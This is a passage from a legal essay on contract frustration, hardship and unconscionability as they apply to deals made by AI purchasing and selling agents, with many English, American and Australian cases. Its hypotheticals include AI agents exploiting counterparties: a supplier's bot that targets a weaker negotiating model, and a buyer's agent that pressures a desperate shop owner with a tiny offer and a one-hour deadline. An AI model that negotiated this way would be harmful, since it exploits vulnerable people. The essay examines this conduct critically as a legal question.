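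Smith rejected this. The lease had detailed provisions for transferring or subletting the building, so the parties had plainly considered that the agency might leave. He also held that any frustration would have been self-induced, because the EU could have done more to ease the agency's exit when it ordered the move. Wallace's *Brexit* (2019) reported that the agency appealed in April 2019. The agency later settled and sublet the offices.

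The rule against self-induced frustration can deny an excuse to people who might think themselves blameless. In *The Super Servant Two* (1990), a company had agreed to carry a drilling rig on one of two special ships. It planned to use the second and promised the first to other customers. The second sank, and the company still had to pay for failing to carry the rig, because it had chosen how to use the remaining ship. The same reasoning would apply if a fire left a supplier with enough coffee for only three of its five customers and its AI agent picked the three most profitable. In England, the other two could probably claim damages.

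### The closed canal and the American rule

American courts use the broader excuse of impracticability, but it has helped few people whose costs merely went up. On 2 October 1956, during the crisis over Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal, a shipping company agreed to carry wheat from the Gulf of Mexico to Iran for the US government. War closed the canal while the ship was on its way. The ship went round the Cape of Good Hope instead, at an extra cost of about 14% of the agreed price, which the company asked the government to pay.

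Wright (1966), in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States*, set out three requirements for the excuse. Something unexpected must have happened, neither the contract nor custom can have put the risk of it on the party seeking relief, and the event must have made performance commercially impracticable. The company failed the third requirement, since the ship could make the longer voyage and the wheat came to no harm. Wright also thought it reasonable to expect shipowners to insure against war. English judges reached a similar result in *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH* (1962), holding that a seller had to ship Sudanese groundnuts round the Cape under a contract signed two days after the wheat deal.

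For sales of goods, section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which nearly every state has adopted, gives sellers the excuse of impracticability. A seller who can still deliver part of the goods must divide them among its customers in a fair and reasonable way and promptly tell each buyer what to expect. Under section 2-616, a buyer who receives that notice can end the affected part of the contract or agree to take the reduced share. If the buyer does neither within a reasonable time, up to 30 days, the contract lapses for the affected deliveries.

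An American supplier with only enough coffee for three customers out of five can therefore keep its excuse by offering everyone 60% of their order. That rule is much easier to build into software than the English one, under which rationing may amount to a breach with every customer. But an agent on the buying side has to know that it must reply to the supplier's notice. If it mistakes the notice for a marketing email and doesn't reply, the café chain loses its right to the 60% after a month.

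### Rules that send the parties back to negotiate

Under English law, frustration ends a contract, so a judge sympathetic to the builder in *Davis* could only release it from the contract or hold it to the original price. Several civil-law countries have hardship rules that allow a contract to continue on new terms. The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules that parties to international commercial contracts can choose to adopt, contain a similar rule.

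| Rule | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| UCC, sections 2-615 and 2-616 | An event contrary to a basic assumption makes the seller's performance impracticable | Seller excused for the delay or shortfall; buyer may cancel or take a reduced share |
| German Civil Code, section 313 | The basis of the contract has changed so seriously that it would be unreasonable to insist on the original terms | Right to have the contract adjusted, or to end it if adjustment will not work |
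| French Civil Code, article 1195 | An unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous for a party who had not accepted that risk | Right to ask for renegotiation; if talks fail, a court can revise or end the contract |
| UNIDROIT Principles, chapter 6, section 2 | Events beyond a party's control fundamentally upset the balance of the contract, and that party had neither assumed the risk nor could reasonably have allowed for it | Right to request renegotiation; if talks fail, a court can adapt or end the contract |

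Suppose the café chain has a two-year contract at £8 a kilogram, and a frost in Brazil pushes the supplier's cost from £6 to £12. In England the supplier must keep delivering at a loss. Under the UNIDROIT Principles it has at least an arguable case, because its costs have doubled. The commentary on the first edition suggested that a 50% change would probably be enough, although later editions dropped the figure. In France the supplier would have to persuade a judge that frost in Brazil was unforeseeable, which is difficult in the coffee trade.

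French law and the UNIDROIT Principles both require the supplier to keep performing while it negotiates. An agent that stopped deliveries when it sent its request would be breaking the contract. These rules also depend on both sides' willingness to bargain, and two agents with fixed price limits could exchange offers for weeks without agreeing. The court's power to set new terms is meant for that situation, but using it for a coffee contract would rarely be worth the legal fees.

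### Who could have dealt with the risk more cheaply?

The terms "radically different" and "impracticable" don't explain why one party should bear a loss that nobody caused. In *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, Posner and Rosenfield (1977) argued on economic grounds that courts should put the risk on the party who could have prevented it or insured against it at the lower cost. They argued that sensible parties would have chosen this themselves, because it lowers the total cost of the deal and they can share the saving through the price.

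Suppose the café chain orders a roasting machine, and there is a 1% chance that a fire at the seller's workshop will stop delivery and cost the chain £20,000 in lost trade. The expected loss is £200. The seller could remove the risk by spending £300 on fire protection, but that exceeds the expected loss. Insurance would cost the chain £220 and the seller £260. The cheapest solution is for the chain to insure, so a court following this test would excuse the seller after a fire. If the contract had put the risk on the seller, the seller would have added £260 to its price, and both sides could have gained by moving the risk to the chain and splitting the £40 difference.

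The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the chance of a fire were 2%, the expected loss would be £400 and insurance would cost more than that, so the £300 of fire protection would become the best option and the seller would bear the risk. A very large seller might not need insurance, because it could absorb an occasional £20,000 loss at an average cost of £200, which is also less than the buyer's premium. A judge deciding the case after the fire cannot reliably tell whether the chance had been 1% or 2%.

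Nine years after the article, Posner applied the test as a federal appeal judge in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co v Carbon County Coal Co* (1986). An Indiana electricity company had agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years, at a price that could rise but not fall below a set minimum. By 1985 it was paying $44 a ton and could buy electricity from other companies for less than it cost to generate it from the coal. Its regulator would not let it pass the extra cost on to customers. The electricity company stopped taking coal, and a jury awarded the coal company $181 million.

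Posner upheld the award. A buyer who fixes a price gains if the market rises and loses if it falls, so the contract had already put this risk on the electricity company. The company also relied on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when certain events beyond its control prevent performance. Posner held that the regulator had only stopped the company from charging customers for a bad bet, not from burning coal. He gave crop failure as an example of when the test does excuse the seller. A farmer already has every reason to prevent blight, and a grain merchant who buys from many farms can absorb the loss of one crop more easily than the farmer can.

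The theory is weak as an account of what businesses want. Benoliel (2020), in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, examined 1,926 commercial contracts that companies had disclosed to the US financial regulator and found that most did not adopt the cheaper-risk-bearer rule. Bayern (2019), in *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law*, adds that a majority left the ordinary legal rule in place and that none of the rest used Posner and Rosenfield's formula explicitly. Some of this may be habit, since lawyers copy old contracts. But these were sophisticated, well-advised firms, and if the rule saved as much money as the theory predicts, at least a few should have written it into their contracts. Bayern also cites the contracts scholar Mel Eisenberg's objection that courts could probably not administer the test, which the roasting machine example supports.

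AI agents might make the test easier to use. An agent that obtained insurance quotes before ordering would leave a record of what each option cost at the time, evidence a judge usually lacks. The two agents could also agree before signing on who carries the risk. For a £20,000 loss, such an agreement was rarely worth an hour of two lawyers' time, but it would be worth a few seconds of computing.

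### Getting a deposit back

Excusing both parties does not settle who keeps money already paid. In England the *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943* governs most cases. Suppose the café chain's agent books a hall for a staff party and pays £2,000 in advance, and the hall burns down a week before the event. By then the owner has spent £600 on hired lighting. The chain can recover its £2,000, but a court may let the owner keep up to £600 if it considers that just. The chain gets back between £1,400 and £2,000, and no longer owes any balance that would have fallen due after the fire.

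The owner's allowance for expenses can only come out of money that the chain had paid or owed before the fire. If the deposit had been £400, the owner could have kept no more than £400 towards its £600 of expenses, and if nothing had been due in advance, it would have recovered none of them under this rule. A separate rule lets a court award payment for a valuable benefit that one side has already received, but unused lighting in a burnt hall does not benefit the chain. The court must normally ignore any insurance payout, and a contract term that deals with the event overrides the Act. An agent that accepts a clause making deposits non-refundable "in all circumstances" may therefore have given up the chain's right to recover the £2,000.

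*Gamerco v ICM* (1995) shows how much discretion the judge has. A Spanish promoter had booked Guns N' Roses for a concert in Madrid on 4 July 1992. Two days before, it learned that the stadium's permit had been withdrawn after a safety report. The judge let the promoter recover its whole advance payment of $412,500 and allowed the band nothing for its expenses, partly because the promoter had lost even more on its own preparations. *Frustration, Restitution and the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943*, a journal note on the case, called the Act's provisions "rather limited and arbitrary". The Act didn't let the promoter claim its own wasted costs, so it depended on the judge taking them into account.

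In *Report 25*, the NSW Law Reform Commission considered whether New South Wales should copy the Act. The state's 1978 statute generally splits such wasted costs equally, so the chain would get £1,700 back. This rule is less flexible than the English one, but it has an advantage for deals between agents, because both sides can work out the refund without asking a judge what is just.

### Why the burnt coffee follows a different rule

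The 1943 Act does not apply to case B. It excludes contracts for specific goods, meaning goods the parties identified when they made the deal, if the contract fails because those goods have perished. The chain bought one particular lot of coffee, so section 7 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979 governs instead. That section cancels the contract if the goods perish through nobody's fault before the risk has passed to the buyer.

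That last condition could leave the café chain paying for the burned coffee. Unless the parties agree otherwise, risk in England passes with ownership, and ownership of specific goods that are ready for delivery normally passes as soon as the contract is made, even if delivery and payment come later. Under these rules, the coffee already belonged to the chain when it burned, so the chain owes £4,000 for it. Courts are fairly willing to infer that the parties meant ownership to pass on delivery or payment, and a supplier that still had to weigh or pack the coffee would usually still have owned it. But an agent buying an identified lot for a business should get a term that keeps the risk with the supplier until delivery. A statute gives English consumers that protection. In the United States, the UCC generally leaves the risk with a merchant seller until the buyer receives the goods, unless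 a carrier is to transport them.

If the risk had not passed, the chain can recover everything it paid in advance. In *Fibrosa* (1942), a Polish company had paid an English manufacturer £1,000 towards machinery that could not be delivered after the German invasion. The House of Lords ordered the manufacturer to return it all, because the buyer had received nothing for its money. The manufacturer could not deduct the cost of the work it had already done on the machines, though it had done a good deal. A coffee supplier that had spent £600 on special packaging could not deduct that cost either, although the hall owner that spent £600 on lighting might keep some or all of that amount.

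Most orders are for generic goods, such as 500 kg of a certain grade of coffee from any source. The supplier usually has no excuse for failing to deliver these, because it can buy more coffee elsewhere, even if the price has doubled. In *Blackburn Bobbin v Allen* (1918), the First World War cut off a seller's usual shipments of Finnish birch, but the seller had to pay damages because the buyer did not know that it kept no stock in England. In *Howell v Coupland* (1876), a farmer who had sold 200 tons of potatoes from named fields was excused when blight destroyed most of the crop. A supplier's agent can therefore protect its user by naming the source in the listing, and the agent of a buyer who needs certainty should prefer a listing that doesn't name one.

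### What an agent should do when the event happens

The first difficulty is noticing that a contract has been frustrated. In England frustration ends a contract automatically, without notice from anyone, so an agent instructed to pay £500 a month for a hall could keep paying after the hall has burned down. Someone has to connect news of the fire with the contract. An agent that monitors deliveries may quickly spot a missing van, but monitoring deliveries won't reveal a change in the law that makes the whole arrangement illegal.

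The agent should then stop any further performance that would be hard to reverse, such as the next payment, while someone checks the legal position. Holding back a payment for a day is very different from announcing that the contract is over, because a party who wrongly declares a contract frustrated usually breaks it, as the electricity company found at a cost of $181 million. The European Medicines Agency acted more safely by stating its position well before the event, and the court decided the point while the agency was still paying rent. Few café chains can get a High Court ruling first, but their agents can leave the decision to declare a contract frustrated to a person.

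The UCC requires sellers to give prompt notice, and under the UNIDROIT Principles a party who fails to give it can owe damages for the resulting harm. Notice also helps both sides limit the loss. A buyer that learns of a warehouse fire on Monday can find other coffee by Wednesday, but it may have to close if it doesn't learn until Friday. Courts look at what each side could have done. Smith treated a party's failure to take an available way out as a strong reason against finding frustration, and he was willing to consider choices the party made before the event.

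An agent can do the most damage when it renegotiates. After the frost, the supplier's bot asks the café chain's agent for £11 a kilogram instead of £8. The agent has instructions to keep the shops stocked, so it agrees. In England the supplier had no excuse for failing to deliver at £8, so the agent has given away £1,500 on a 500 kg order. If the agent usually handles the chain's orders, the supplier may be able to rely on the agent's apparent authority to change them. The other side's representative may also lack authority. When the canal closed in 1956, the shipping company asked for more money from a Department of Agriculture employee who had almost no authority to grant it, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Transatlantic Financing Corp. United States*. An agent should check who can approve a change before it relies on one.

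A party can also refuse a substitute that looks reasonable. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), sanctions had disrupted payments in dollars, and one side offered euros and promised to cover any exchange costs. The UK Supreme Court held that the other side did not have to accept them, even though the contract's force majeure clause required reasonable efforts to overcome the problem. A helpful agent would probably have taken the euros, and its user might have been glad, but the agent would have given up a right that only the user could waive.

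### Should an agent that foresees more get less relief?

An AI agent can read weather forecasts, shipping news and company filings in many languages before it places an order. If courts refuse to excuse a party who could have foreseen an event, people who use better software might be excused less often.

English and American judges apply foreseeability less strictly. Smith accepted that Brexit was foreseeable in 2011, when the parties committed to the lease, but only as a theoretical possibility, and he drew no conclusion from their failure to plan for it. He treated foreseeability as one factor, which matters when an event was likely enough that the parties should have allowed for it in the contract. Wright likewise held that people may recognise a risk without agreeing who should bear it. French law is stricter because article 1195 applies only to unforeseeable changes. A supplier whose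 agent had printed out a frost warning would find it hard to rely on that article.

The law should arguably expect more of a user with a capable agent. If the agent can check a warehouse's fire record for a few pence, prevention has become cheaper, and Posner and Rosenfield's test would move the risk towards whoever can use that information. But being able to list an event doesn't mean being able to do something about it. A language model asked what might go wrong with a coffee order can easily list fires, frosts, strikes and coups. If every listed event counted as foreseen, anyone who had asked the question would lose the excuse, and firms would have a reason to buy agents that ask fewer such questions.

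A better rule would depend on how specific the warning was and what the agent could easily have done about it. An agent that read on Tuesday that the fire brigade had closed the warehouse, and on Wednesday prepaid £4,000 for coffee stored there, has a weak case for being excused. If both sides' agents had seen the warning and neither raised it, the judge couldn't tell from their foresight who took the risk, and would have to go back to the contract.

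### Can software predict what the parties would have agreed?

When a contract is silent about an event, American judges often ask what the parties would have agreed if they had thought of it. Posner described the judge's task this way in the coal case. English judges have become sceptical of the question. Smith quoted Lord Hailsham, who said he had "not the least idea" what the parties to an earlier lease would have said. Recent evidence suggests that the rest of the contract is a better guide to what the parties would have agreed than Lord Hailsham supposed.

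*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) took three real contracts, hid one negotiated clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The human readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges. The study also ran six AI models 20 times each. Members of the public were right 55% of the time and the lawyers 59%, while the models averaged 88%.

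One of the contracts was close to a frustration case. A performer hurt in a fall had to cancel a concert, and readers had to decide whether the booking agency would still get its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency the full commission unless its gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Only 32% of the public answered correctly, compared with more than 90% for the leading models. When the researchers withheld the contract, the models did barely better than chance on this dispute, so they must have been using the contract's text.

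The models were weaker on details and on unusual deals. A follow-up question asked about the limits of each hidden clause, and the models got both questions right only 54% of the time (people managed 26%). On a contract for drinks bottles, all 84 model runs that answered the first question correctly then got the price wrong. Rewriting the contracts to favour the other side cut the models' accuracy to 60%. In a second study of 119 recent commercial contracts, the models averaged 87%, but only about 60% when the hidden clause departed from the usual legal or market rule. All six models missed the same five contracts. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to expect the same normal terms.

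A bigger problem for frustration is that every hidden clause dealt with something the parties had thought about and written down, whereas a court needs help with events they never considered. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that such gaps may be harder, and that their method offers little where the parties disagreed or deliberately left a point open. They propose treating the predictions as evidence that each side can challenge, with the judge still giving reasons. That seems right for a dispute over who pays when a show is cancelled. The predictions would be a much less convincing reason to release someone from a lease because of Brexit, since the English test also requires a judge to consider what is just once the event has happened.

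Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett went further in *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017), describing contracts in which the parties agree on a general aim and software works out the specific terms from data as circumstances change. After a frost, such a contract might set a new coffee price automatically, so neither side would need to plead hardship. It could also leave less room for frustration, because English courts apply the doctrine only if the contract does not already deal with the event. But the parties would be relying on the software most in situations nobody had imagined, and the results on unusual clauses give some reason for caution. Smith also warned that something truly unforeseen can defeat even a contract that seems to provide for everything.

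Ordinary self-executing code has the opposite weakness, since it cannot adjust to anything its programmer left out. Jeremy Sklaroff argued in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017) that businesses lose valuable flexibility when they give up vague terms and the freedom to overlook a breach. If a program is set to release the hall's final £3,000 on the morning of the party, it will do so even if the hall has burned down, much as some blockchain programs kept executing through a market crash. Frustration ended the contract at the time of the fire, so the chain is entitled to the money back, but it now has to recover £3,000 that a person would not have paid.

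## Exploitative deals: unconscionability in the cases

In case C the supplier's bot got the café chain's agent to pay £14 a kilogram for £8 coffee, with a two-year renewal and no refunds. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a bargain because it is unconscionable, but usually only when it is very one-sided and the party that lost out had little chance to protect itself.

### The stereo and the sliding scale

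Ora Lee Williams was raising seven children in Washington on a government allowance of $218 a month. From 1957 she bought household goods on instalments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company. A clause in the small print spread each payment across all her purchases, so she would own none of them until she had paid for them all. By early 1962 she owed only $164. She then bought a stereo for $515 and fell behind on her payments, and the shop tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957.

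In *Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965), a federal appeal court held that judges could refuse to enforce such a contract. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that unconscionability generally combines "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party with terms unreasonably favourable to the other. The shop knew how little Williams had, because the back of the contract recorded her allowance. Wright sent the case back for the trial court to find out how the shop had made the deal, without deciding whether the clause failed his test.

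The legal scholar Arthur Leff named the two halves of the test in *Unconscionability and the Code* (1967). Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties reached the deal, for example through hidden terms or pressure to sign. Substantive unconscionability concerns what the deal contains, such as an extreme price. Leff criticized the doctrine and complained that the UCC's drafters had never explained what "unconscionable" meant.

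Under section 2-302 of the UCC, a judge who finds that a contract or clause was unconscionable when the parties made it can refuse to enforce the whole contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit the clause's effect. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) describes how American courts came to apply the section on a sliding scale. A court still needs some of each kind of unfairness, but more of one makes up for less of the other.

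In *Carboni v Arrospide* (1991), a borrower who could not get a loan elsewhere had agreed to pay 200% interest on $99,000, ten times the standard rate. The Californian court thought the rate was extreme enough to be unconscionable even if the procedural unfairness was slight. In *A&M Produce v FMC* (1982), another Californian case, a farming company had bought a tomato-sorting machine that could not cope with its crop. The seller's preprinted form disclaimed all warranties and ruled out compensation for lost profits. The court refused to enforce those terms, which shows that businesses can use the doctrine too.

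Procedure mattered more in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned C$400 to C$600 a week. To get the work, he had clicked "I agree" on a long standard contract that sent any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting a claim there cost about US$14,500, most of his yearly income, and the contract did not mention the fee. Seven of the nine judges held the arbitration clause unconscionable, which let his lawsuit continue in Ontario.

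Uber had asked the court to require proof that the stronger party knowingly took advantage of the weaker one. The majority refused, because accidental exploitation does the weaker party just as much harm. They also reasoned that the two sides of a standard-form contract often never deal with each other, so requiring knowledge would exclude most of these contracts from the doctrine. Russell Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but on the ground that it denied Heller access to justice. Suzanne Côté, dissenting, would have held Heller to the agreement to arbitrate.

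### What the bank knew

Australian courts pay much closer attention to what the stronger party knew. Their leading case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). The Amadios were Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English and little formal education, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Unconscionability*. Their son's building company owed the bank money, and the bank knew the company was in serious trouble. The bank manager came to their home with a mortgage guaranteeing the debt and collected their signatures without explaining it, as Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* recounts. The Amadios believed they were risking no more than $50,000, but the guarantee had no limit, and the bank later demanded nearly $240,000.

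The High Court of Australia released the couple. Three of the five judges did so on the ground of unconscionable dealing, which has three parts:

- The weaker party was under a special disadvantage, meaning one that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests. Unequal bargaining power is not enough.
- The stronger party knew of the disadvantage, or knew facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it.
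- The stronger party took advantage of it.

Once the weaker party proves this, the stronger one must show that the deal was fair, just and reasonable.

Later Australian judges made the test harder to meet. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a gambler who had lost A$20.5 million at a casino argued that it had exploited his addiction. He lost, and the judges wrote that the stronger party must have had "a predatory state of mind". Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*, object that nothing in *Amadio* required such a state of mind. They would also give relief for "transactional neglect", where the stronger party knew enough about the other's disadvantage and carelessly failed to take reasonable steps to avoid profiting from it.

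English law is at least as demanding. Under *Alec Lobb v Total Oil* (1983), the weaker party must have been at a serious disadvantage, the stronger party must have exploited it in a morally culpable way, and the resulting deal must be oppressive as well as harsh. The claimants, who ran a garage that was short of money, lost. They had signed a long, restrictive deal with an oil company against their own solicitor's advice.

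In *BOM v BOK*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2018), the country's highest court, thought *Amadio* left too much to each judge's sense of fairness. A husband in acute grief had signed a deed that put his property in trust for his son. His wife, the boy's mother, had prepared the deed and had practised as a lawyer. The court set the deed aside but applied a deliberately narrow test. The weaker party must have suffered from an infirmity, such as poverty, ignorance or a physical, mental or emotional weakness, that was serious enough to acutely affect his ability to look after his own interests. The other party must have exploited that infirmity when it was, or should have been, evident to them.

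The Singapore test may not be narrower. Bigwood (2019), in *Knocking Down the Straw Man*, argued that Australian courts had applied *Amadio* so cautiously that it covered less than the new Singapore rule. The wording may still matter for software, because a company such as a café chain can be at a disadvantage in a negotiation, but it is hard to see how it could have an infirmity.

### A disadvantage shared by every customer

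Cheong and Zou want to adapt these doctrines to contracts made by AI. Their example is a travel insurer whose model sets prices from weather reports, travel warnings and the mood on social media. It may quote different prices to two identical customers, and it keeps no record that would explain why.

The customers cannot understand the insurer's system or challenge its results. Cheong and Zou would treat this as a special disadvantage shared by a whole class of people, even if none of them is old, ill or poor. The insurer may know nothing about any particular customer, so a court should ask whether a reasonable insurer ought to have known that its system would make it hard for customers to protect themselves. If the insurer should have foreseen this and still provided no explanations, human oversight or way to opt out, that failure could count as exploitation.

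The first step of this argument is the weakest. Hardly anyone understands how an airline sets its fares, but a traveller can see that a seat costs £300 and look for a cheaper one. If opacity alone were a special disadvantage, nearly every customer of a large online business would have one, and the word "special" would mean very little. The argument works better for things that a customer can't judge before buying. A traveller can compare the prices of two insurance policies, but not the hidden models the insurers will use to decide whether to pay a claim.

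Australian legislation may make this step unnecessary. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law bans unconscionable conduct in trade or commerce and can apply to a "system of conduct" even if nobody has identified an individual victim. JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight* notes that the Full Federal Court does not require a special disadvantage under the statute, though the High Court has yet to settle the point.

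### The college that stopped phoning its students

Cheong and Zou rely heavily on the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered online courses. The government paid the fees, and students still enrolled on the census date owed it the money. The college's recruiters earned a 20% commission on each student who stayed past that date.

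The college knew that this arrangement was attracting the wrong students. Over two years it had recorded more than 200 complaints about recruiters, according to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*. It had two safeguards. Staff phoned new students to check they understood the debt, and the college withdrew those who never appeared online and could not be reached. In September 2015 it dropped both to increase its profits. Over the following year enrolments rose about twentyfold, and the share of students who failed to finish rose from roughly 93% to nearly 100%. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery puts the revenue from unwitting or unsuitable students at about $54 million.

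All seven High Court judges rejected the college's argument that it had never intended to sign up people who would get nothing from its courses. Most thought intention was unnecessary, since a court can consider what was reasonably foreseeable. Michelle Gordon and James Edelman held that the college did intend the harm, because a company's intentions can be found in the systems it designs. The college had tried to make more money by removing controls that protected students, so a court could infer that it meant to profit from the absence of those controls. Mallesons, another law firm, later reported a $30 million penalty.

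### Can a firm exploit someone by accident?

*Productivity Partners* fits some sales software well. Suppose the coffee supplier's bot has to refer any price more than 50% above the market to a manager. Complaints show that small buyers keep accepting such prices without understanding the renewal terms, but the supplier then removes the check because it slows down sales. The supplier would be in much the same position as the college, and it could not defend itself by pointing out that no employee had targeted the café chain.

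The case is much less help if the bot has taught itself to add renewal clauses whenever the other side seems inexperienced, and nobody at the supplier has noticed. Two of the High Court judges distinguished the college's well-known problems from the "mere risk" in a commercial decision that turns out badly. Cheong and Zou rightly note that section 21 does not mention knowledge, but the college knew about the risks, so the decision does not show that a court would find against a firm that did not know what its software was doing. Bigwood and colleagues' proposal would not fill this gap, because it still requires the stronger party to know about the disadvantage.

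So the objection that an unintended outcome is not exploitation has some force, especially when a regulator seeks a $30 million penalty. It is less convincing when the café chain only wants to cancel the renewal. A court can conclude that the supplier shouldn't keep the benefit of a term neither side chose, even if the supplier didn't behave wickedly. The Canadian approach in *Uber* allows for this. Even in Australia, a supplier's claim of ignorance becomes harder to believe after the first few complaints.

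### The cost of a vague rule

The other main objection is that businesses need to know which contracts will stand. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought the doctrine gave clear answers only in egregious cases, and most cases are not egregious. Edelman acknowledged this difficulty even while ruling against the college. *Birds and unconscionability* (barnoldlaw, 2024) records him repeating the complaint that unconscionability is about as useful to lawyers as the category "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist.

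Australian judges have disagreed about very similar facts. In *ASIC v Kobelt* (2019), a shopkeeper in the South Australian outback sold used cars on expensive credit to Aboriginal customers, many of whom could barely read or work with numbers. The customers gave him their bank cards and PINs so he could withdraw the repayments. The High Court held by four to three that this was not unconscionable, partly because many customers valued the arrangement. A lawyer advising the shopkeeper beforehand could not have confidently predicted the result.

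This is a strong argument against treating every opaque pricing model as suspect, because insurers and shops would not know how much explanation was enough. It is weaker against a rule about removing safeguards, because a firm that has identified a risk, built a check and received complaints can see where the danger is, and can usually keep the check at little cost. Slow litigation adds to the uncertainty, though. The High Court decided the case almost nine years after the college stopped phoning its students.

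### When the user's agent is the weak one

In case C the café chain might argue that its agent was a much weaker negotiator than the supplier's bot. Researchers have measured how far stronger agents out-bargain weaker ones, so the supplier may well have known about the gap. But the chain chose its agent, and a company that sends a poor negotiator normally has to accept the result. The chain could also have set a maximum price.

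But courts have helped people whose weakness was partly their own doing. In the Australian case of *Blomley v Ryan* (1956), an elderly farmer who had been drinking rum heavily sold his property for much less than it was worth. The court set the sale aside because the buyer's side could see his condition and took advantage of it. So the chain's choice of agent should not automatically defeat its claim. What the supplier's bot did would matter more. If it offered everyone coffee at £14 and some agents accepted, the supplier only charged a high price, but its conduct would resemble the buyer's in *Blomley* if the logs show that the bot recognised a model known to give way after three refusals and raised the price for that reason.

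The chain would still have to show that the weakness was its own. Its owner could read a contract but wasn't looking. It would be different for a blind shopper, or one with very little English, who uses an agent because she can't check the terms herself. If her agent failed, she would have no protection, and a seller who knew this would be in a similar position to the bank in *Amadio*. In England and Australia, an agent's weakness should probably count for much more when it adds to the user's own.

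American law gives the chain a better chance. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, argues that a user who never saw the checkout page has a stronger procedural argument than someone who clicked through it. Courts usually answer complaints about online terms by saying the customer could have read them, but here only the agent could. The firm still expects judges to be reluctant to find such terms unconscionable, since terms are no harsher when software accepts them. The chain's case is also weaker because its agent could read every clause in seconds, which is more than most human shoppers manage, and because the chain chose to stay away from the checkout.

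The price alone would probably not be enough. At £14 the chain is paying 75% over the market rate, while the borrower in *Carboni* was paying ten times the standard rate. The renewal is worse, because if it means a delivery every month for two years, the chain would overpay by £72,000 at current prices. Section 2-302 would let an American judge strike out the renewal and leave the chain to pay £7,000 for the coffee it has already received. That result seems sensible, but it is harder to reach in England, where rescission normally undoes the whole contract.

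### When the user's agent does the exploiting

Now suppose the café chain's agent is looking for a used roasting machine, and its only instruction is to pay as little as possible. A shop owner who is going out of business messages that she needs money for rent by Friday and has no idea what her machine is worth. The agent works out that it would fetch £9,000. It offers £1,000, adds that the offer expires in an hour, and gets the machine.

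Courts have long given relief to people in desperate situations. In the English case of *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), a tug master told a ship in danger that his price was "£1,000 or no rope", and the court cut it to £200. The shop owner's situation was less dramatic, but she was short of money, did not know the value and could not wait. In Canada she would have a good claim, because the court would not need to find that anyone at the chain meant to exploit her. An American court could also consider the extreme price alongside the pressure to decide.

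In England she would have to show that the chain knowingly took advantage of her. The agent's messages prove that it had the relevant facts, but as with the mistaken £0.80 listing, it is unclear whether a court would treat the chain as knowing them too. The court should, because the chain benefits from what its agent learns about a seller.

The chain's manager might also read the messages the next morning and decide to keep the machine. Some Australian judges have suggested that keeping a benefit can be unconscionable even if getting it was not. In his dissent in the cryptocurrency case, Mance IJ took a similar view of a trader who recognised an error as soon as he learned of it. In an article that Cheong and Zou cite, Bigwood and Ridge disagree because they think exploitation has to happen when the parties make the deal. Their view gives businesses more certainty, since a contract would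 not become voidable merely because someone later read the chat log. But it assumes that a person took part in making the deal. If the manager first learns of the sale from the chat log, the decision to keep the machine is the only human decision about this seller that a court can examine.

Section 21 covers buying as well as selling, so an Australian regulator could also look at the pattern across many purchases. If the agent's provider had tested a rule that stopped the agent from setting deadlines for distressed sellers, then dropped the rule because users saved less money, the provider would have trouble distinguishing its conduct from Captain Cook College's. The provider is acting in trade or commerce, even though a person selling a keyboard from home is not.

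### Terms that blame the user for everything

Providers can try to protect themselves through the terms users accept when they sign up. For example, a clause might make the user responsible for every act and error of the agent and limit the provider's liability to one month's $20 subscription. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* (2026) warns that disclaimers putting all responsibility on users might be open to an unconscionability challenge.

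The procedural argument is easy to make, since users can't negotiate such terms and few will read them. But American courts have upheld many similar clauses. Cheong and Zou cite *Feldman v Google* (2007), in which a judge enforced online advertising terms that disclaimed all warranties and gave customers 60 days to report billing errors. They also cite a 2010 decision under New York law that upheld a software licence with a full disclaimer. So the user's case would depend mainly on the substance of the terms.

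*A&M Produce* suggests how a court might assess that. The farming company could not have known how fast the machine would sort tomatoes, but the manufacturer could. Similarly, a provider can fairly ask users to bear the cost of a vague instruction such as "at a reasonable price", or of a spending limit they chose not to set. Making users pay because the agent reads 250-gram prices as kilogram prices is much harder to justify if the provider knew about the fault and users could not have found it. A clause that treats both kinds of loss alike is more vulnerable than one that covers only the user's own choices. A disputes clause may be the most vulnerable of all if, like Uber's, it requires arbitration that costs thousands, even for a £200 complaint.

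English users have better tools than unconscionability. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, many exclusions in a business's standard terms are enforceable only if they are reasonable. Neither Act requires proof that anyone exploited a weakness.

If a court refused to enforce the provider's disclaimer, that would not release the café chain from its contract with the coffee supplier. The chain could try to recover its loss from the provider, but it would have to prove that the provider had broken a promise or failed to take reasonable care.

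### What extreme cases show about ordinary ones

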